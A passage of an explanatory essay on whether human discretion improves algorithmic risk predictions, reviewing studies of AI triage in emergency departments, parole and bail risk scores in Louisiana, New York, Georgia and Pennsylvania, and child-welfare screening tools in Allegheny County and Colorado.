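Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so at least some were probably overriding the AI too often or too seldom. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54 percent of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. But a clot can dissolve under treatment, and doctors do not rescan everyone, so the share of overrides that were wrong may not be 54 percent. Patient mortality did not change after the rollout.

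### Language models at the triage desk

The models discussed so far used numbers or images. Language models can read a nurse's notes, so they could in principle take in much of the information that gave the doctors their advantage over the Glasgow-Blatchford score.

Most tests of this question give the model a finished record and compare its answer with the priority level that staff assigned. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models this way on 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level as the physicians for 61.7 percent of patients. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the notes on pairs of children from a pool of 228,104 visits and asked it to pick the more urgent case. It was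 right 73 percent of the time, and more often when the difference in urgency was large.

In a seven-month French study, a language model did better than nurses at triage, with a composite score of 2.5 compared with −4.3 for the nurses (Lansiaux, 2025, *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models*). It is hard to tell from the composite score how many patients would have been better off with the model's triage.

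The Greek study cannot show whether the models or the physicians were right, because it used the physicians' decisions as the correct answers. A model that spotted a dangerous case the physicians had missed would have scored lower for it. Both this study and the pediatric study tested models from 2025, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

Another problem with a finished record is that it helps the model, since somebody has already decided what to ask and what to write down. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed some of this help by giving six language models conversations between a nurse and a patient, 425 written by a language model and 50 by clinicians. The models had to assign a priority level at five points as each conversation unfolded. The score measured agreement with the correct level, where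 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and larger errors counted for more. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.93, while the best model scored 0.30.

All six models had done better on completed records. As the title indicates, they fixed on the patient's first complaint and failed to revise their view as more came out. The models had the same words as the clinicians, so the weakness was in how they used the evidence. Newer models may well overcome this weakness, but until a hospital has checked that a model does, it shouldn't take a good result on completed records as evidence that the model can do triage live. Even in this test, the nurse in the conversation chose the questions, not the model.

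### One bed, two patients

When there isn't enough care for everyone who needs it, triage takes more than prediction. Suppose one intensive-care bed is free. Anna has an 80 percent chance of dying without it and a 60 percent chance with it. Ben has a 40 percent chance of dying without it and a 5 percent chance with it. A score that predicts death without intensive care ranks Anna first. But the bed lowers her risk by 20 percentage points and Ben's by 35. In 100 such pairs, giving the bed to the patient like Ben would save 15 more lives.

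Part of this is still a prediction problem, since the hospital needs to know how much each patient would benefit and not just how sick each one is. But even if the hospital knew the benefit exactly, it would still have to decide whether to save the most lives or help the sickest first. Now suppose the bed would lower both patients' risk by 30 points, but Anna is 35 and Ben is 80, and Ben arrived an hour earlier. The hospital could count years of life, go by order of arrival or draw lots.

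Scarcity can also make a nurse's knowledge more valuable. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 5, her view was worth nothing because the hospital admitted the patient whatever she said. Now suppose only one bed is left, another patient has a risk of 0.40, and the bed helps people in proportion to their risk. The first patient should get the bed if the nurse correctly puts their risk at 0.50, but not if she correctly puts it at 0.20. The value of admitting one patient now depends on who else is waiting, so the hospital can't calculate boundary regret for each patient separately.

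None of this gives the nurse special insight into which patient deserves the bed, because no outcome can show whether that judgment was right. People who are publicly accountable for the rule for allocating beds should set it before the emergency begins. A hidden choice of rule can also distort which patients get human review. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* warns that if the rewards are wrong or contested, a system that assigns human review by boundary regret will give some groups of patients too little of it. It recommends asking people what they value and checking which groups lose out on review.

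### What would settle the question

A hospital could test whether its nurses have residual expertise. Each nurse would rate every patient's risk before seeing the model's prediction. The hospital would then train two versions of the best model it could use, one with the nurses' ratings and one without. That model might be one that reads the notes. If the version with the ratings predicted better on new patients, the nurses would know something the model could not get from the record. Alur and colleagues suggest such a comparison for cases where patients have too many recorded facts to match in pairs. It would take many patients, since only 44 of their 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients could provide any evidence.

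The hospital would also have to follow up the patients it sent home as carefully as those it admitted, and decide in advance how bad each kind of mistake is. Otherwise it could not tell whether the better forecasts would have led to better decisions.

A randomized trial to determine whether the nurse or the model should make the final decision would need at least three groups. In one, the model would set priorities from the record alone. In another, it would also use the nurse's rating. In the third, the nurse would see the model's prediction and decide for herself. If the second group did better than the first, the nurse's knowledge would be worth collecting. A case for letting her overrule the model on grounds of accuracy would require the third group to do better than the second.

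## Does discretion improve release decisions? Evidence from parole and bail

Since August 2024, a Louisiana law has prevented the state's parole board from hearing prisoners whose computerized risk score is moderate or high, regardless of what members might learn by meeting them. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have such scores, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal-justice experts told ProPublica, which investigated the law with Verite News, that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population.

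### Louisiana's bar on hearings

The score comes from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which researchers at Louisiana State University and the state corrections department built with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that the aim was to find the people most likely to return to prison and give them addiction counseling, therapy and job training. Officials began using the score in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several. In March 2024, Governor Jeff Landry signed a law requiring prisoners to have a low-risk score to get a parole hearing.

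According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), TIGER is at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the 13-question tool it replaced. Its developers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people who had left the state's prisons. Accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend and wrongly predicting that they won't, so a legislator can't use the 80 percent figure to choose a cutoff score. Early on, the score also helped people get out. Andrew Hundley, who was sentenced to life for a murder he committed as a teenager, won parole in 2016 partly because of a low score, and now runs an organization that helps others leaving prison.

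The score is based mostly on facts from before the prison term, such as the crime, the person's age at first arrest, his work history and any earlier parole violations. It does not reflect anything he has done in prison to change.

Calvin Alexander, who is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, was 70 and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges when the law took effect. In prison he had trained for a trade, joined a drug treatment program, taken anger management classes and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, officials wrote to him that his moderate score made him ineligible. Parole violations weigh heavily in TIGER, and he had violated an earlier parole, from a 1994 conviction, by drinking and staying out after curfew.

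Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, including two revoked paroles. At his 2021 hearing, the prison's warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later, he was sober, worked full-time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

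Allen's success doesn't show that the score was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, the other 60 do not, and he may simply have been one of the 60. To find out whether the board could tell the two groups apart, somebody would have to follow everyone it released with a moderate score, and the 2024 law stops the state from adding to that group. The law also leaves no room for Meehl's broken-leg exceptions, even for a man in a wheelchair. (A wheelchair is less of an obstacle to selling drugs than to burglary, so the board might still have turned Alexander down.)

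### Why paroles fell

Landry took office in January 2024. A later analysis by ProPublica compared his first two years with the two before.

| | Two years before | First two years under Landry |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

The score accounts for only part of the fall in paroles. If the board had kept granting parole in 48 percent of hearings, the drop in hearings alone would have reduced the number of paroles to about 343. The rest of the fall came from a lower grant rate among people whom the score had not excluded.

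The score is only one reason for the drop in hearings. Prisoners now need a clean disciplinary record for three years, up from one. A 2017 law had also made many more nonviolent prisoners eligible, and most of them had been released by 2020. The board canceled at least 70 hearings because of the score in the first four and a half months, which is the clearest sign of the score's own effect. That count excludes people who never got a hearing date.

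The new law requires a unanimous vote for parole, whereas a majority used to be enough for some crimes. If each of three members votes yes 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority will favor release in 78 percent of cases, but all three will in only 34 percent. Landry has also appointed five of the board's seven members. Two of those appointees have voted for parole in only about 21 percent of cases, while the chair, whom his predecessor appointed, has done so almost twice as often. The board's director adds that a larger share of the remaining prisoners committed violent or sexual crimes.

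Discretion can be as hard on a prisoner as a risk score. Police arrested Tyrone Charles for armed robbery when he was 20, and he went before a three-member parole panel at 53. Steve Prator, who had been police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery, cast the only vote against him, which was enough to keep Charles in prison.

According to the state's figures, 22.2 percent of the people the old board paroled returned within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those who served their full sentences. The difference may reflect good choices by the board, which was supposed to pick the safer prisoners, but parolees also get supervision. The figures don't show how much of the difference came from the board's judgment, or whether a formula would have chosen better.

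Legal scholar Sonja Starr argues that the bar may violate the Constitution's ban on retroactively increasing a sentence, because people already in prison had the prospect of parole when courts sentenced them. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described the board's power in May as largely ceded to an algorithm.

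### New York: how far a board can stray from risk

Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, make the strongest case that a parole board's discretion can fail to improve its decisions. They trained a model on 4,168 men whom New York's board released between 2012 and 2015. The model predicted whether each man would be arrested within three years, using 91 facts such as age, sentence and earlier arrests. They then ranked all the men the board had considered, including those it refused, by predicted risk and estimated what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk men first. The table gives their results for 2015.

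| | Released | Arrested within three years | Arrested for a violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's decisions | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| Same number released, lowest risk first | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| The same, if refused men were twice as risky as predicted | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| As many released as possible without raising either arrest rate | 80% | up to 33% | up to 6% |
| The same, if refused men were twice as risky as predicted | 49% | up to 33% | up to 6% |

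Under the most cautious assumption, the board could have more than doubled releases without raising the arrest rate. Because that rate is the share of released men who are arrested, releasing twice as many would still mean more arrests over the next three years. Many of those arrests might have happened later anyway, since most prisoners are eventually released.

The board's choices were only slightly safer than releasing everyone. Laqueur and Copus predict that if the board had released everyone from 2012 to 2015, 35 percent would have been arrested for any offense and 8 percent for a violent felony. Among the men it did release, the figures were 31 and 6.9 percent.

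All of this depends on the predictions for men who stayed in prison, and the selective-labels problem can make those predictions wrong. Suppose 100 men have identical records, but the board reads letters in which 50 of them threaten a witness. It releases the other 50, and five are arrested. A model trained on the released men's records will predict a 10 percent risk for all 100. If 20 of the 50 letter-writers would have been arrested, the true rate for the group is 25 percent, and a researcher who trusted the model would wrongly conclude that the board had kept 50 low-risk men in prison.

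Laqueur and Copus looked for this error in three ways. They began with 3,642 men whom the board refused parole and later heard again. From the records, they predicted that these men had an average 20 percent chance of parole at the first hearing. If the board had known unfavorable information that was missing from the records, it should have released far fewer than 20 percent at the second hearing, but it released 24 percent. The men might have changed between the hearings, which were usually two years apart. But those with the best predicted chances at the first hearing were also the most likely to be released at the second, which would be unlikely if the predictions had been badly wrong.

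That check concerns why the board refused people. To assess how dangerous they were, the researchers looked at 6,784 men who had been refused parole and later left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted their overall arrests well but underestimated arrests for violent felonies, predicting 9 percent when the actual figure was 11.7 percent. This check cannot cover men with life sentences, because those sentences never end.

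The last check tested the model's predictions after the board began releasing more people. In 2017, after critical press coverage and the appointment of six new commissioners, the board released 31 percent of applicants, up from 20 percent. Within a year, 17.6 percent of the released men were arrested, compared with a predicted 15 percent. If the whole gap came from the extra men whom the old board would have refused, their risk was about 50 percent higher than predicted. The violent-arrest rate matched the prediction. The board therefore seemed to have a little information that the model lacked, but the researchers' most cautious estimates assume an error of 100 percent, twice as large as any they found.

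They admit they can't tell whether the board misjudged risk or cared about something else. About 1 percent of the men it released after a second-degree murder sentence were arrested for a violent offense, compared with almost 12 percent of those released after third-degree burglary. In Louisiana, Nordyke told LSU that none of the second-degree murderers released over 15 years had returned to prison. A board concerned only with future violence would probably have released more murderers and fewer burglars. New York's board may have wanted murderers to serve longer as punishment, an omitted payoff that state law allows it to consider. It may also have feared bad publicity if one of them killed again, which is a poor reason to keep a man who is unlikely to be violent in prison.

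### Georgia: a board that tracked risk

Kuziemko's study of Georgia, *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, was much more favorable to discretion. Kuziemko examined whether the state's parole board gave longer terms to riskier people. This is hard to test because prisoners normally serve the term the board sets. If a man serves 20 months and stays out of trouble after release, the board may have overestimated his risk, or the 20 months may have reduced it.

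In 1981, an emergency release made the time some prisoners served differ from the time the parole board had set. Local jails were overcrowded, and the governor ordered the state prisons to make room. Officials listed nonviolent prisoners by the release dates the board had already set and, on March 18, released them in that order until they had enough beds. Two men might both leave after 12 months, although the board had wanted one to serve 14 and the other 20.

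Among 519 of these prisoners, comparing people who had served the same time, each extra month the board had recommended was associated with a rise of about 3.6 percentage points in the chance of returning to prison within three years. The man with the 20-month recommendation would therefore be about 22 points more likely to return than the man with the 14-month recommendation. Each extra month actually served was associated with a fall of about 3.3 points.

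The board also seems to have known much about prisoners' risk that a formula using only age, criminal record, offense and employment would have missed. When Kuziemko took account of those facts, the link between the recommendation and the risk shrank by less than a quarter. But the board may have been relying on disciplinary infractions or completed courses, which Georgia did not yet record in its database. If so, the state could have put them in a formula too.

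The results from Georgia and New York are compatible, because a board's decisions can contain some information about risk and still be much worse than a model's. Kuziemko asked whether the decisions contained any such information, while Laqueur and Copus asked how far they were from the best a model could do. The prisoners also differed. Georgia's were nonviolent and had fairly short sentences, so the board had less reason to think about punishment or press coverage.

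### What happens when reform stops paying

New York's calculation treats each man's risk as fixed, whatever rule decides his release. Kuziemko argues that the rule can change the risk. In her model, the expected harm from releasing a prisoner after t months is

r(t) = R − βt,

where R is his starting risk and β is how much each month lowers it. If C is the cost of keeping him in prison for another month, the best time to release him is when r(t) falls to C, which is after

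t* = (R − C) / β months.

Suppose R is 30, C is 10 and β is 1, so a good board would release a prisoner after 20 months. If he takes drug treatment seriously and lowers R to 24, the board should release him after 14 months, six months earlier. He would gain nothing from that effort under a fixed sentence or a score based only on facts about his past.

Georgia created a natural experiment when it required people convicted of certain crimes after 1997, mostly assault and robbery, to serve at least 90 percent of their sentences. Most people convicted of these crimes had already been serving nearly that long, so the reform mainly took away their hope of getting out early. Kuziemko compared affected prisoners with those the reform did not affect, before and after the change.

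About 22 percent of the prisoners in Kuziemko's sample returned to prison within three years. The reform raised that figure by 5 to 7 percentage points for the prisoners it covered, relative to the others. The covered prisoners also completed about 0.13 fewer rehabilitation courses a year, against an average of 0.58, and committed about 0.1 more disciplinary infractions, against an average of 0.77. These last two results are weaker. The increase in infractions is statistically clear only when the 2 percent of prisoners with the most infractions are excluded, and prisons were getting better at recording courses during the same years. Longer sentences are unlikely to explain the rise in returns, since she found that time in prison reduced returns.

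A state court struck down Georgia's reform in 2006. Louisiana's bar is stricter for the people it covers, because Georgia still let the board decide the last 10 percent of the sentence. Louisiana's low-risk prisoners still have a reason to behave, since they need a clean record to get a hearing, but prisoners with a moderate score can't get one however hard they try. Alexander told ProPublica that prisoners had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. He is only one witness, but Georgia's experience makes his account plausible.

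A test of accuracy would not reveal this harm. Even if TIGER predicted reoffending just as accurately without people's conduct in prison as with it, leaving conduct out could still make everyone more dangerous, because they would have less reason to change.

None of this proves that a board has to make the decision. Kuziemko notes that she compared discretion only with fixed sentences. A state could give prisoners a reason to complete courses by writing a rule that takes a month off for each one. She suggests that such a rule might work better than parole if the same programs help everybody. If one man changes by studying for a high-school diploma and another by studying the Bible, it might be better to tell both that they have to convince a board. That relies on board members being able to tell whether a prisoner has changed or is only acting as if he has, and parole boards get little of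 the feedback they would need to learn this.

### Pennsylvania: giving the board a forecast

Pennsylvania kept its parole board's discretion but in 2012 began giving members a machine-learning forecast for each prisoner. The forecast predicted whether the prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime or not arrested at all, and came with a rating of its reliability. Berk, who had worked on the forecasts, evaluated the results in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2016).

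Fifty-eight percent of the people the board released at their first hearing were arrested within two years. Berk projected that the figure would have been about 27 percent if the board had released only those who were forecast not to be arrested.

During the first six months, only some forecasts were ready in time for the hearing, which created something close to an experiment. The board paroled 62 percent of first-time applicants without a forecast and 58 percent of those with one. With or without a forecast, it was more likely to release the people whom the model rated as safer. Members had other risk tools and much of the same information, so the forecasts often added little.

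Berk thinks the forecasts may still have changed which people were released. He fitted a model to the decisions the board made with forecasts and applied it to the cases decided without them. The model predicted refusal for 17 percent of the people the board had paroled and parole for 48 percent of those it had refused. This is weak evidence because the result could have been the same if the forecasts had changed nothing. If the board paroled 62 percent of these people, the model's predictions differed from its decisions in about 29 percent of cases, and Berk reports that such models got the board's decisions wrong about 30 percent of the time anyway.

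The evidence on later arrests is more encouraging. Berk compared 10,381 people released before and after the forecasts became routine, and found that the odds of an arrest, relative to no arrest, fell by 34 percent for violent crimes and 19 percent for nonviolent crimes. In a group where 3.6 percent would otherwise be arrested for violence and 29 percent for something else, these reductions would lower those shares to about 2.5 and 25 percent. But other changes around the same time, such as in how officers supervised parolees, could have contributed. Berk knew of no such change, though he acknowledges that the drop looks large for a board whose decisions had barely shifted.

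### Whose overrides help?

Average results for a board can hide large differences between its members. Researchers have looked at individual overrides mainly in probation, prisons and bail.

Corrections staff in Canada use a scored interview called the LS/CMI, and can change the risk level it produces if they think a case is unusual. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, found that these changes made the levels worse at predicting reoffending. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) had found the same in Ontario. Such results can mislead if staff supervise people more closely after raising their risk level, because closer supervision may prevent some crimes and uncover others.

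Bail offers a better test because courts release most defendants, so more of the outcomes are visible, and because some judges are much stricter than others who hear similar cases. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used these differences to study New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. As Laqueur and Copus explain, the method fits a model to defendants whom strict judges released, then tests it on the larger group whom lenient judges released, which includes people a strict judge would have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime.

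The method works less well for parole because it can't assess release rates higher than that of the most lenient decision-maker. If the most lenient board member releases 40 percent of applicants, the method provides no evidence about the other 60 percent.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined what happened when bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

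This is a reason to grant judges the power to override based on their individual records, as Meehl's break-even test would suggest. A court would have to check that successful judges kept succeeding in new cases, since a few in any large group will look skilled by luck. This would be harder for parole boards than for courts, because board members usually vote in panels, hear fewer cases and wait years for the results.

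### How a state could test its board

Louisiana could start by testing its parole board's judgment on past cases. Between 2018 and 2024, the board released people with moderate risk scores, including Allen. Suppose 200 of them had an average predicted risk of 40 percent, so 80 would be expected to return to prison, but only 50 did. Either the board picked the safer people or supervision helped them. The board's judgment would be the more likely explanation if low-risk parolees under the same supervision returned about as often as their scores predicted.

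A board could also have each member record an estimate of the prisoner's risk, separately from the vote, before seeing the score. Researchers could then distinguish a member who forecasts badly from one who forecasts well but refuses parole as punishment, which nobody can do with New York's records.

Selective labels would remain a problem until a state released some of the people its board wanted to keep. Louisiana could do this fairly gently because of its unanimity rule. When a single member blocks a release, as in Charles's case, the state could decide by lottery whether the majority prevails. People who lost the lottery would be no worse off than they are now, and the outcomes for those released would show whether the dissenters had seen a real danger.

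To learn how release rules affect prisoners' incentives, a state would have to assign the rules years before the hearing, so that prisoners had time to respond. It could tell some new arrivals that a score based on their past will decide their release, others that the score will also count their conduct in prison, and the rest that a parole board will decide. If the second group reoffended no more than the third, a rule could encourage reform as well as a board does. If the second group finished more courses than the third but were arrested more often after release, they would have been taking courses to improve their scores without reforming, and it would be worth paying for a board that questions prisoners.

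## Does the recorded outcome capture what matters? Evidence from child welfare

Parole researchers usually judge a forecast by later arrests, which are made by the police rather than the parole board. But child-welfare tools usually predict whether a child will enter foster care, which depends partly on the agency using the tool. A model can predict this outcome well by reproducing the agency's habits, including those that have little to do with how much danger a child is in.

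### What goes into the score

Allegheny County's hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county investigates allegations of physical or sexual abuse separately, without the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). The tool covers neglect, which ranges from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*.

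The tool uses county records on every child and adult whom the screener lists on the report. The main ones are earlier child-welfare reports, criminal history and publicly funded mental-health care, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). The first version also used records of welfare benefits, which the county dropped in 2018 when it added birth records.

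That first version combined two models. One predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years of investigating, and the other predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Screeners saw only the highest score any child received from either model. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the example of an older child who scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and a younger one who scores 7 and 11. The screen would show 15, which reflects only the risk of another report. The county later acknowledged that this second model was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect, and the tool now predicts foster care.

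The screener also hears things that the records leave out. Some parents in custody disputes keep reporting each other. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers called these "retaliation reports" and discounted them, although each one adds to the family's history and tends to raise the score. Cheng and colleagues watched a worker handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The score was low enough to close the report by default, but the worker wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and somebody had made a similar one before. Another family scored 20, the maximum, but the worker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody.

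Screeners mostly ask whether a child is safe now, while the tool forecasts outcomes over the next two years. Some workers found the longer view a useful addition, but others thought it had little to do with their job.

### How predicting removal can repeat the past

One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the county's involvement was bound to increase the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children."

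Suppose an agency receives reports about 1,000 children in a poor district and 1,000 in a rich one, and 100 children in each district are in real danger. The agency has time to investigate 900 reports. Out of habit, it investigates 600 from the poor district and 300 from the rich one, without knowing which children are in danger, and it removes every endangered child it finds. It therefore removes about 60 children in the poor district and 30 in the rich one. A model trained on these records will put the risk at 6 percent in the poor district and 3 percent in the rich one, although the danger is the same.

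If the agency now starts with the highest scores, it will spend all 900 investigations on the poor district. It will find about 90 endangered children, the same total as before, but none of the 100 in the rich district. The new records will contain no removals from the rich district, so a model retrained on them will rate every child there as safe.

Developers can reduce this problem by predicting what happens after an investigation, because 10 percent of the investigated children in each district were in danger. Allegheny's removal model did this. But the model would still reproduce any bias in investigators' decisions. If investigators remove children more readily from a dirty apartment than from a dirty house, a model that predicts removals perfectly will rate the children in dirty apartments as more likely to be removed.

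Removal still has some value as a target. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool in Colorado. Its designers chose foster care placement as the target because it was one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files. Grimon and Mills checked the tool's scores against hospital records, which the agency does not control. Children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that researchers associate with abuse and neglect, and the pattern was similar across racial and income groups.

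### What workers did when the score was wrong

For more than a year after the AFST's launch, a software fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports on which workers had discretion and compared them with the scores shown at the time.

Workers often compensated for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They compensated less well for scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports labeled "mandatory" and 57 percent of those labeled that way by mistake.

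In this study, the "correct" score is the one the model would have produced with correct inputs, and it may not match the child's actual danger. Workers could open the original records, so they may have read the facts that the software had turned into zeros. That is a good reason to keep people in the process, but it doesn't show that they had tacit knowledge or any information beyond the model's intended inputs.

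The county's decisions after the investigations are better evidence. Among investigated families with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15 percent of the others. The investigators had not seen the scores. But opening a case is another decision by the same agency, so it is not an independent measure of harm.

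Workers may also have become less independent since the fault, which dates from 2016 and 2017. Screeners then had experience of deciding without a score, but when Kawakami and colleagues visited in 2021, at least four of the nine they interviewed had never done the job without one. Workers said an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the mandatory label. Some admitted following the score against their own judgment, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." Another said the score had never changed their recommendation, then switched to recommending an investigation while a researcher watched, because the score was high.

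Workers have difficulty correcting a tool when they don't know how it works. The county told its staff little about the model, partly to stop them from manipulating the inputs. Workers experimented on their own, for example by leaving out a relative and checking whether the score changed. They concluded that more people on a report meant a higher score. They were right about parents and alleged perpetrators, but the model lowers the score as the number of children rises.

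### Black and white families

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the county had let the tool decide, investigating every report that scored 15 or more. In reports where workers had discretion, the county would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers who saw the score investigated 62 percent of the Black children and 53 percent of the white children, a gap of 9 points.

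The county then supplied corrected data, and the same researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table uses the corrected figures.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
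| Workers who see the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool, at 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| The tool, "mandatory" reports only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Workers narrowed the gap compared with the tool alone, but it stayed about the same as before the tool was introduced. Investigating more families doesn't fully explain the tool's wider gap, because the last rule would have investigated far fewer families than the workers did, and its gap is still wider than theirs.

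Workers gave several reasons for departing from the score. One pointed out that the county has records of poor families' therapy but not of the private therapy that richer families use. Five said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. One of the five described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist in five years. The worker believed that the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white.

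A smaller gap in investigation rates is not necessarily better. If Black children in these reports were in more danger on average, investigating both groups at the same rate would leave more of the endangered Black children without help. The researchers tried to compare the tool's accuracy with the workers' by checking decisions against later removals and repeat reports. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent, but with the corrected data the figures were 48.4 percent and 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues now say that nobody can tell from these data which is more accurate. The outcomes also depended on what the workers had decided, since an investigation can lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened.

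The county's evaluation is more favorable to the tool. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023) reports that racial differences in outcomes shrank after the county introduced the tool, and may have disappeared for removals. It attributes this to the tool together with changes in policy and practice. Both findings could be true, because the county assessed workers who had the tool, while Cheng and colleagues asked what the tool would do without the workers.

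### A trial that measured injuries

Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, and used hospital records to measure harm to children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they chose about 30 percent for investigation. The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for some households, picked at random, but not for the others. The score summarized the family's history and did not account for the new allegation, which a worker read aloud first.

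The researchers followed 4,681 children and combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm. The table shows the index and some of its parts. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Change when teams had the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Visits with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
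| Emergency and other urgent visits | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with diagnosed maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, and the improvement is about a ninth of that gap.

The injury result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the comparison of the worst 1 percent. A simple count of visits in these categories fell by 13 percent, with a p-value of 0.100. One of the tool's developers also co-leads the wider research program that includes the trial. But all six kinds of visit became less frequent, and when technical problems kept a team from seeing a score, the children did no better than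 those in the control group. The score probably made children safer, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate within each range of scores, not by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the families with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent. Children the teams decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than equivalent children in the control group, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognizing who was safe.

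Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider what had changed. The teams' notes mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Workers may also have considered whether an investigation would help. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the past year, so another investigation might have achieved little. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to think about the family's history.

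Under this explanation, the flaws of the proxy outcome do less damage, because a forecast of removal can usefully summarize a long case file even if it would be a poor rule for choosing whom to investigate.

The law did not allow a group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favored the tool, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether it would have protected children better than workers with the score did. The evidence on fairness is clearer, because the tool alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than workers did without it.

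Hospital visits are also a proxy. They can miss a child who is hungry or humiliated at home, and an avoidable emergency visit for asthma may reflect a family's poor access to a doctor more than neglect. But a hospital index is a better check on the agency's decisions than removals are, because it does not simply repeat those decisions.

### What neither can foresee

Neither workers nor models can predict some harm. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used the survey data behind Lundberg and colleagues' interviews to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent would lose a job. The best models were only slightly better than a simple formula using four facts, three about the mother and one earlier measure related to the outcome. For eviction and job loss, they barely improved on predicting the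 average for everyone.

The Challenge included no predictions from caseworkers, so it doesn't measure their skill. But caseworkers would probably have struggled too, since some of the causes found in the interviews, such as Charles's online classes, arose years after the survey data ended.

The Colorado tool's forecasts are very uncertain, even though they cover only two years. The tool estimates a 48 percent chance of removal to foster care for a child with the top score, and a 14 percent chance for a child with a score of 15. It is easier for a screener to find out who is in the house tonight than for a screener or a model to forecast the next two years.

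### Missed children and watched families

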